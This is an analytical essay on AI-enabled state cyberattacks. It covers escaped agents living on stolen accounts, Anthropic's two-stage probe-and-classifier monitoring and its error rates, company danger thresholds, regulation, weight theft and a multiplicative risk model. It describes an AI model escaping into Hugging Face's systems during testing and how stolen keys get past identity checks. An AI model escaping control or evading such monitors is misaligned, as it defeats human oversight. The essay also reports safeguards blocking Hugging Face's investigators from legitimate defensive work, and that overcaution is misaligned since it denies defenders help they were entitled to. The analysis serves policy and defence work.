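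An escaped agent might avoid the problem by using stolen accounts with AI companies, as some criminals do. It could keep running only as long as it stole new accounts faster than the companies closed them. Such an agent would be more practical in the short term than Dubber and Lazar's scattered model, but also easier to stop.

An agent that solved these problems would still face the difficulties that human hackers face with physical equipment. It might lock water utilities in many towns out of their controllers but be unable to cause lasting damage. A long-lived agent that repeatedly disrupts badly protected services is therefore more plausible than one that causes mass casualties, though the disruption could still be very expensive.

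### An accident that looks like an attack

An agent could start an international crisis without surviving for months. Hugging Face reported its break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible, and it announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not realise its own models were involved until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. According to Irregular Warfare Initiative, Hugging Face's investigators had also tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the investigators used Chinese open-weight models instead.

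If a military AI agent strayed into a rival's nuclear command network during a crisis, its government might wrongly deny responsibility in good faith. The rival would have little reason to believe the denial and could see it as further evidence of an attack. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear hotline centres to communicate about cyber incidents, which could help them clear up a misunderstanding. The centres would be of little use, though, if the government at fault did not know what its agent had done.

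Serious escalation has been rare partly because human operators have carefully limited what their attacks do, as an article in Just Security notes. Automated monitoring could replace some of that care. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. A military could not use them unchanged, because its agents are supposed to break into computers. Its monitoring would have to distinguish permitted targets from forbidden ones, perhaps on a network nobody on its side had seen before.

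## Oversight of models, access and operators

When a state uses a commercial AI model to attack a network, at least three groups could stop it. The company that runs the model can refuse a request or close an account, but only on its own service. The government that regulates the company can delay a model's release or demand better safeguards, but it has little power over developers abroad. The officials who command the hackers can, if they want to, forbid an attack regardless of which model the hackers use.

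### How a developer blocks an attack

Fable, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos, blocks requests for risky work such as writing exploits. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Fable 5.1 uses a probe, a program that monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything that seems related to hacking. A separate AI model then examines the flagged conversations and helps decide which to block. On most of Anthropic's products, an older, weaker model answers the blocked requests instead.

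Using two stages helps because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are malicious, and each stage catches 99% of the malicious conversations but wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. The probe would flag 99 malicious conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones. If the second stage's mistakes were independent of the probe's, it would block about 98 malicious conversations and 100 innocent ones. So about half of the blocked conversations would still be innocent, and many of those would probably come from security professionals.

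Anthropic also tries to block tasks that help attackers more than defenders. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, which a program's developers have, but not in compiled programs, which is how most customers receive software. This rule would block the main work of GTG-10007, which used Claude to search network appliances for zero-days. It would also prevent a hospital from using the model to check an old firewall whose maker won't share the code.

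Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, but the drop alone cannot confirm this, because a filter that misses more attacks would also block fewer requests. Anthropic had described getting past Fable 5.1's safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

Access to Anthropic's strongest models has widened during the year. In April, Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because its abilities had grown so much, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive work. By November, organisations could apply to use Mythos 5.2 through a Cyber Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Business customers outside the programme can use a product in which the model scans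 their code for flaws, which gives them its findings but doesn't let them set it hacking tasks of their choice.

### How long misuse lasted

Developers catch much of the remaining misuse by monitoring accounts, which takes time. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 within two weeks of its first confirmed attack activity, but other misuse in Anthropic's September report lasted longer. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one stolen API key, the secret code that connects a customer's software to a model, for about three weeks. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. GTG-10007 searched for flaws for at least a month. Campaigns that Anthropic never noticed may have lasted longer.

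AI agents can do a lot of damage in two weeks. One ShinyHunters affiliate stole login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Monitoring that takes weeks can cut short a long spying campaign, but it will usually come too late to prevent a quick theft or sabotage.

### Where companies draw the danger line

Twelve AI developers had published policies on dangerous capabilities when METR compiled *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for cyberattacks but define them differently.

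| Company and policy | Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Tier 1 | Give meaningful help with known attack techniques, though large operations still need people |
| | Tier 2 | Run whole operations by itself, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to keep its access |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws |
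| | Critical | Find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | Cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |

In September, Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but said the model was getting closer to Tier 2. In one test, which left out some of Firefox's defences, it wrote working exploits for known flaws in the browser in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Anthropic said it had not yet seen the new offensive capability that Tier 2 requires.

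The requirement for new techniques is a poor guide to danger, because neither GTG-1002 nor the groups using ARTEX needed them. A model that could run thousands of ordinary attacks without human involvement would be too autonomous for Tier 1 but not inventive enough for Tier 2.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3 Codex. It now says GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, which is very close to its definition of Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra also took over the Zero Energy test network when given only a general goal, though nobody was defending the network. The 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for High models, and also during development for Critical ones. The escape into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing shows why safeguards during development matter.

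Google said in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had set off its early warning for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. Google has since released Gemini 4, so this finding is out of date for its newest models. Google's levels are also hard for outsiders to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) noted that they are qualitative and that Google's framework gives no details of the "ongoing analysis" behind them.

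The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writing that its decisions on new models are "ultimately" a matter of "vibes". He was discussing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI and automated research. But the cyber tiers do not specify a test score either.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests a threshold that a model would cross if it could solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. The developer would then have to check the identity of anyone who wanted to use the model's advanced hacking abilities. Mythos Preview, which appeared the following April, would very probably have crossed this threshold, since it solved even a 12-hour task every time in AISI's tests. A numerical threshold makes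 it harder for a company to argue that its model falls just short, but a score on short tasks is a crude measure of the damage a model could do.

Companies can also weaken their own rules. Anthropic's original policy promised to pause development if the company could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic reasons that if one careful company stopped, less careful rivals would set the pace. That may be true, but every developer can use the same argument, and no developer will pause if they all do.

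### What governments can require

California's SB 53 makes part of this system binding. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic published its cyber tiers to comply. According to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and can be fined for breaking their own commitments. Each company still chooses its own thresholds.

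The US government has mostly relied on requests. A June 2026 executive order set up what Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes as a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government before release. The government can access the models for up to 30 days, and the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, just after their launch. They did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then agreed to a government request to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in Lawfare, argued that the result was a licensing system in practice. This seems right, because a company that has seen a rival lose its best products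 for 19 days has a strong reason to agree to a voluntary request.

In early November the administration was refusing to release information about its licensing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without published standards, outsiders cannot tell which abilities would lead the government to block a model, or whether it would treat all companies alike.

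Congress is considering three proposals that would give the government explicit powers over new models, but none is law. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 14-fold in that time.

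Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing and for regulators who could block releases and even internal training. Such rules could also protect large companies from smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply, so his support does not prove that the rules would work.

The European Union's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following the accompanying Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

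According to METR's sample policy, developers who follow the Code must always assess cyber offence, meaning the risk that a model makes large, sophisticated attacks much easier or more damaging. They must make a full assessment before release and, for their most capable models, usually at least every six months.

The method is much less settled. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts disagree on what it would be. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 195,000 questions from popular AI tests with the abilities that developers should assess under the Code. About 93% of the relevant questions were about hallucination or unreliable performance. This is a good reason not to rely on general tests, but the study included no specialised hacking tests, so it cannot show whether AISI's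 simulated networks would fill the gap.

The Code also requires developers to protect their models from theft, except models less capable than one that anyone can download. Guarding a model achieves little when a better one is freely available, but the rule will cover fewer models as open-weight models improve.

### Who approves a government's own attacks

None of these laws does much to restrain a government's own hackers. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the US federal government.

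In the United States, the president must approve covert action in writing. A 2018 presidential memorandum allowed the defence secretary to approve many military cyber operations without taking each one through the White House. The memorandum is classified, so the public does not know its exact limits. The secretary must notify Congress's defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. Because this notice comes after the operation, Congress can object to later operations but cannot prevent the one reported.

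The Pentagon's best-known rule on human control, its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it excludes cyberspace capabilities. General Eubank's statement that a human remained in the loop for the Army's AI agents therefore described current practice rather than a requirement of the directive. He also expected the agents to do more on their own.

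Britain's National Cyber Force promised in 2023 that its operations would be accountable, precise and calibrated. A minister must issue a warrant for much of GCHQ's hacking, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This need not mean approving each attack, because people can exercise control by setting the weapon's limits in advance. It is unclear whether an AI agent that steals files or locks a controller would count as such a weapon.

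China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have not published rules on who must approve a cyber operation or whether a person must review what an AI agent does. Their commanders may still have strict secret rules, since a clumsy attack can ruin a valuable spying operation. But outsiders cannot check this, and the rules might not apply to the contractors and tolerated criminals who do some of the work.

### What international law adds

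In 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, with the support of the United States, China and Russia. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyberattacks.

The norms do little about two of the most worrying possibilities. Volt Typhoon's hidden access has caused no known damage, so China could argue that it breaks neither rule. If a military AI agent shut down another country's power station by mistake, the government that deployed it could say it had not intended the damage. The norms are most useful for condemning an attack that a government clearly ordered.

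The law of armed conflict is binding, but only during an armed conflict, so it does not cover most peacetime intrusions by states. In a war, commanders must direct attacks only at military targets, take precautions to protect civilians, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. They could not do this reliably with an AI agent that picks its own route through unfamiliar networks, unless they limited where it could go. Governments disagree about whether deleting data alone counts as an attack under these rules.

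In peacetime, the UN Charter forbids the use of force, and other rules forbid coercive interference in a country's affairs. International law generally holds a state responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. A government would therefore struggle to avoid responsibility by blaming its AI agent, but the victim would first have to prove that the agent belonged to that government.

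More than 50 states have endorsed a US-led 2023 declaration on the military use of AI, which calls for a responsible chain of command and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding, and China and Russia have not endorsed it.

### Open models and stolen keys

At least seven Chinese developers offered capable open-weight models in June 2026, according to CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026). Developers can train such models to refuse harmful requests, but users can remove much of that training, and no company can monitor how people use the models or recall the files. Agent frameworks have the same problem. Thousands of copies of ARTEX remained after its withdrawal.

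The abilities of restricted American models may also spread to open ones through distillation, training one model on another's answers. Just Security warned that a distilled model can keep much of the original's ability while losing some of its safeguards. If its developer releases the distilled model's files, the company that made the original cannot monitor or ban the people who use them.

Stolen keys let attackers use closed models too. A thief's requests appear to come from a legitimate customer, who also pays for them. Some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day, and the worst cases reached $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. Underground shops resell stolen access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. At the highest price, the 1.4 billion tokens that Vapor Panda's planning agents read in one intrusion would cost only $35,000.

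Identity checks are weak against stolen keys because each key belongs to a real customer who passed the check. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but Anthropic said the group never got access. A company can at least stop the damage by cancelling a stolen key once someone notices the theft.

### If someone steals the model itself

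A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below level three on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. Level three is meant to stop most organised criminals, level four most operations by leading intelligence services, and level five those services' highest-priority operations.

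Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* noted that Reuters could not independently verify the report. Anthropic told Reuters that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, and that the company keeps some security measures secret to avoid helping attackers. OpenAI said that it uses several layers of protection and that model security is one of its main priorities.

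Anthropic's reply is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, but not the main finding. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that the company had acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was not sufficient against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading AI developer had reached the necessary level. None of these accounts describes a successful theft.

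Anthropic's security also falls short of its own advice. Its policy recommends roughly level-four security for any developer whose models dramatically speed up AI research, or which expects them to. In a November securities filing, Anthropic said it had met this condition, based on what it expected from future models. The recommendation is for the whole industry and not a promise, but by this standard the company's models are becoming powerful faster than it can secure them.

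Anthropic has started to improve its security. Mathur reported that the company delayed training its next model from November to January, built highly restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they would need to isolate systems from outside networks and restrict what employees can see. Such measures slow research, so a company in a close race may put them off. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought governments should require companies to do more.

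### Whether defenders should have the same models

Keeping the strongest models from the public gives defenders time to fix their software before attackers have equally good tools. Evidence so far suggests restrictions can work for a while, since Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos up to August 2026.

The head start helps only if defenders can use it. Leading open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Financial Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model tests limits of global cyber defences* described a concern that companies would find more flaws than they could deal with. Nearly seven months after Project Glasswing began, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. At that pace, much of the head start would run out before the repairs were finished.

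The head start may also be shorter for finding flaws than for exploiting them. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* reports that security researchers thought a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI matched the latest American models at finding bugs, though it lagged at other tasks. If attackers can already download a model that is good at finding bugs, withholding a similar one from volunteers who maintain important software mostly hurts those volunteers.

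Safeguards can also block defenders in an emergency, as Anthropic's did with Hugging Face's investigators. A company that wants defenders to use its models needs to verify those defenders before an attack, or be able to do so within minutes.

Wider access still increases the risk of theft, because each approved organisation is another place from which someone can steal a key. If each has a 1% chance of losing one in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 39% with 50 organisations and almost 100% with 1,000. The developer would have to assume that attackers will get some keys, and monitor approved users closely too.

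The best compromise is probably to let almost everyone use strong models to find and fix flaws in their own code, while limiting exploit-writing and autonomous attacks to verified users. Small organisations would lose little, since a water utility needs to install a patch or disconnect a controller far more than it needs to write an exploit. These limits would not stop a state that has a good model of its own. They would also fail if a state stole the weights, so developers have more reason to spend money on protecting the weights than on making their filters slightly stricter.

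## Testing the claim that effectiveness and oversight decide the outcome

The strongest version of the claim is that AI-assisted state operations stay contained at models' present ability, and will become systemic only if models grow much more effective while oversight fails to keep up. This version is easy to refute because of the word "only". NotPetya caused systemic disruption in 2017 without any known help from AI, so a state that wants to do something similar doesn't have to wait for better models.

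A more defensible version of the claim is that effectiveness and oversight affect the probability of systemic harm more than any other factor does. Testing this requires comparing their effects with those of the attackers' intent and the victims' ability to defend themselves and recover.

### Who holds a version of the claim

Dubber and Lazar come close to the strong version of this claim, because the catastrophe they fear requires a very capable agent that its makers can no longer control.

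The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious. It found that AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger, and that its effect on the number of attacks was unknown. Fully autonomous attacks remained limited because models lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. In the report's account, whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on access to models, research funding and deployment standards, so oversight is one influence among several.

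In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a forecast that depended on defence. It saw a "realistic possibility", roughly 40 to 50% on the British government's probability scale, that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if security measures lagged or did not change. It also thought fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" by 2027, which still means about 25 to 35% on the same scale.

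Both documents came out before OpenAI's models took over AISI's Zero Energy network, so the doubts in them about long attacks are now out of date, at least for networks that nobody is actively defending.

Other researchers give reasons to reject the claim. If Maschmeyer is right, attackers will still have to trade off speed, intensity and control, no matter how good their tools are. Borghard and Lonergan attribute restraint mainly to what governments stand to lose.

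### The risk as a chain

One way to compare these influences is to write the risk as a multiplication:

expected systemic events per year = attempts × chance of access × chance of disruption × chance of spread × chance that containment fails

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose states make 1,000 serious attempts a year, half get in, and 2% of those 500 intrusions disrupt a service. That makes ten disruptions a year. If 1% of disruptions spread to other organisations, and defenders fail to contain a tenth of those, the result is 0.01 events a year, or one per century.

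If better models raise the chance of access from 0.5 to 1, the risk doubles to one event every 50 years. Better access can't raise it any further, because attackers would already be getting into every target. Raising the chance of spread from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies the risk by ten, to one event per decade. The numbers are invented, but the more often a step already succeeds, the less risk improving it can add.

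| Step | Value in the example | Most it could multiply the risk | What AI has done so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 a year | No fixed limit | Let small teams attack hundreds of organisations at once |
| Access | 0.5 | 2 times | Made old passwords and known flaws quicker to exploit |
| Disruption | 0.02 | 50 times | Led some victims to shut down services, but caused no confirmed physical damage |
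| Spread | 0.01 | 100 times | Helped hackers exploit a supplier's access to its customers, with no reported sabotage |
| Failed containment | 0.1 | 10 times | Given defenders less time to respond |

AI's best-documented gains are in the number of attempts and in access. Ten times as many attempts raise the risk as much as a tenfold rise in spread if the extra attempts are as dangerous as the old ones, though many probably aren't. For example, an agent that breaks into 200 small firms has made 200 attempts, but few of those firms could pass the damage on to anyone else.

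Some AI developers' danger thresholds also concern the early steps. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists several numerical ones. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks, which would mainly increase the number of attempts. Meta's threshold covers flaws that expert teams would need a month or more to find, which mostly affects access. xAI based its threshold on the final harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company could measure the first two in a laboratory, but xAI's depends on what happens after the model answers.

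### Why the steps are not independent

People often estimate each step separately and multiply the averages, which can badly misstate the risk. Suppose only one team in ten can cause disruption at all. That team carries out a tenth of all intrusions and disrupts a service in 20% of its own, and 10% of those disruptions spread. Averaged over all ten teams, the chances are 2% and 1%, as in the example above, and multiplying them gives 0.02%. But the skilled team's chance of doing both is 2%, so the true figure across all intrusions is 0.2%. Multiplying the averages understates the risk tenfold because the same team is good at both steps.

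Dependence can also lower the risk. An attack that spreads quickly is hard to miss, so defenders may respond sooner. If a tenfold rise in spread also halved the chance that containment fails, the risk would rise fivefold rather than tenfold.

Jackson and colleagues discuss using Bayesian networks to handle this. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Analysts can update the whole network when they learn something new, such as a test score or the details of a real attack. But large networks need many probabilities, and experts are often poor at estimating them.

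Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps became an established method in the nuclear industry, where a 1975 American study traced how failures of parts could lead to a reactor accident. Engineers could list most of those failures in advance. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can do this for advanced AI, because some of the worst events are ones nobody has thought of. An estimate made by multiplying steps leaves out the probability of any route that its makers did not imagine.

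One proposal would have a group write detailed disaster scenarios while insurance underwriters independently estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. The proposal would improve the list of scenarios, but the underwriters would still have little data for events that have never happened.

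### A risk model of nine attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on such a chain. It models nine kinds of attack, each with a particular attacker, target and method. The attackers range from amateurs sending false invoices to the best units of leading states. In two scenarios, state-level hackers sabotage American electricity companies, one medium-sized and one large. In another, a state steals designs from a weapons maker.

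Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is itself a product of steps from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms without AI, the estimate is:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular test problem. The problems came from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Nine security experts made estimates, discussed them and revised them. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five imaginary experts. A computer then drew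 many random combinations from the estimates to produce a range of possible losses.

The best AI of autumn 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and AI that could solve every test problem raised the total risk further. In some scenarios AI raised the risk mainly by increasing the number of attackers, and in others by making attacks more successful or more damaging.

The estimated risk fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms, partly because the simulated experts predicted that unreliable AI would hinder skilled hackers. GTG-1002 lost time to Claude's invented findings but still broke into several organisations, so the espionage result looks doubtful. Murray and colleagues also note that the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

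The ranges are wide. With the AI of the time, the simulated experts' estimates for ransomware against smaller firms ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, a factor of roughly 200. The human experts expected a much larger increase from AI than the simulated ones did. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which seems right.

The models' omissions matter more for the claim about effectiveness and oversight than their wide ranges do. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI, so safeguards have no effect. They also leave out the possibility that defenders adopt AI or change their behaviour. They have no separate factor for spread, and the method does not estimate extreme losses separately. The results therefore support the idea that more effective AI models increase ordinary cyber losses, but they can't show whether oversight would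 prevent this or whether the losses would become systemic.

Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to a model. That would be a useful start, but testing the whole claim would also require factors for spread and recovery.

### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues came closer to asking about catastrophe in their survey. In three rounds between September and November 2025, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would add no new AI safeguards, and again assuming that those bodies would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

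For AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks combined, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years was 21% without new safeguards and 12% with them. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 4.6% and 2.5% a year. The 95% confidence interval for the 21% estimate, 15.1% to 27.5%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average, so the true risk could easily lie outside it.

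A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy and privacy. NotPetya would fall well short. But the question covered harm over five years, and the harm did not have to come from a single event. Some estimates put the cost of ordinary cybercrime at hundreds of billions of dollars, so an expert could have reached the threshold by adding up many contained attacks.

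The experts' answers support part of the claim, because they expected safeguards to cut the risk by about 43%, leaving more than half of it in place. This estimate doesn't isolate the effect of oversight, since the survey didn't specify the details of "pragmatic" efforts, which could include better backups as well as stricter control of models.

The 272 experts each rated only risks within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated any one risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts had no proven forecasting records and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The fall from 21% to 12% is probably more informative than either number, but it still reflects opinions about unspecified policies.

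### Does intent matter more than ability?

The hackers who disrupted American water systems in July 2026 needed exposed controllers, which were plentiful, and a willingness to interfere with a public service, which is less common. As far as anyone knows, they did not need advanced AI. The SolarWinds spies, by contrast, could have disrupted thousands of organisations but only wanted to spy on a few.

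Intent can change the risk quickly. Suppose 1% of the state intruders who could disrupt a service want to do so in peacetime, and a war raises that share to 20%. The number of disruptions would rise 20-fold without any improvement in AI. In the earlier example, better access could at most double the risk.

Murray and colleagues' models of electricity sabotage assume some restraint. In the larger attack, hackers cut power to about a million customers, aiming to cause billions of dollars in losses without doing enough damage to guarantee retaliation. A government that no longer feared retaliation might use the same access to do far more damage.

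However, ability can affect intent. A cheap and reliable attack tempts governments that would never have spent years preparing one. In the ransomware model, the simulated experts estimated that the most likely number of criminal groups was ten without AI, about 12 with the AI of 2025, and 18 with AI that could solve every test problem. The number of states would not grow in this way, but more of them could acquire a serious cyber force.

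The evidence would favor intent if a state with excellent models held access for years, did nothing until a war began, and then caused widespread disruption with ordinary tools. It would favor ability if disruption increased as models improved while the states involved and their quarrels stayed the same. Volt Typhoon's inactivity fits both explanations, because outsiders don't know whether the group is choosing to wait or has not yet learned to operate the equipment.

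Intent seems to matter more than ability in whether a given state attacks a given country next year, but over several years ability matters more because it determines how many governments can attack.

### Does recovery matter more than oversight?

Manual controls limited the Ukrainian blackouts, and backups helped keep Polish customers warm. Neither measure required anyone to supervise an AI model. In the earlier example, oversight that prevented half of all attempts would reduce the risk from 0.01 to 0.005 events a year. Better recovery that cut the chance of failed containment from 10% to 2% would instead reduce it to 0.002.

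Recovery also works against attackers whom no AI company can ban. A state with its own model can ignore Anthropic's filters, but offline backups can still help its victims recover.

The best argument for oversight is that it can protect many organisations at once, while each hospital and water utility has to pay for its own defences. Saeri and colleagues argue that for some of the most serious risks, measures by downstream companies and users would come too late or be too small. The NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027, and expected a large share of systems to fall behind. Attackers can use a tool that fails half the time, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that defenders in critical sectors hesitate to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check their quality.

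A campaign that hit many similar organisations would be a good test. If those with manual controls and offline backups recovered quickly whichever model the attackers used, that would suggest that the ability to recover decides the outcome. It would count against this explanation if prepared and unprepared organisations suffered equally. A lasting fall in attacks after developers restricted a model would be evidence that oversight matters. The 19-day withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 could not provide this evidence, because Anthropic had found no malicious hacking with either model.

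Against states, recovery probably deserves more weight than it gets in debates about AI, although it does little about espionage.

### What if weaker models are enough?

Oversight of the leading developers is much less useful if attackers can do nearly as well without those developers' models, as many ARTEX users already seem to be doing with cheap Chinese models.

Suppose a freely available model makes the expected damage from cyberattacks four times what it would be without AI, and the best restricted model makes it five times. Even perfect control of the restricted model would reduce the damage only from five to four, or by 20%. If the free model only doubled the damage, the same control would reduce it by 60%. The value of oversight therefore depends on how much more capable the restricted model is, and how much attackers need that extra capability.

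The gap is probably already small for attempts and access, because so many targets have old passwords or unpatched software. It may be much larger for difficult steps, such as getting through a well-protected supplier's network to reach its customers. Those steps could increase systemic risk the most, so controlling the best models could be worthwhile even if it barely affects the number of ordinary break-ins.

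If attackers lost access to a leading model, switched to an open one and succeeded just as often, that would be good evidence that oversight of leading developers matters little. The opposite view would gain support if, over a long period, only hackers using stolen access to the best models broke into well-defended organisations. Investigators would have to know which model the hackers used, and they can seldom tell that from a victim's network.
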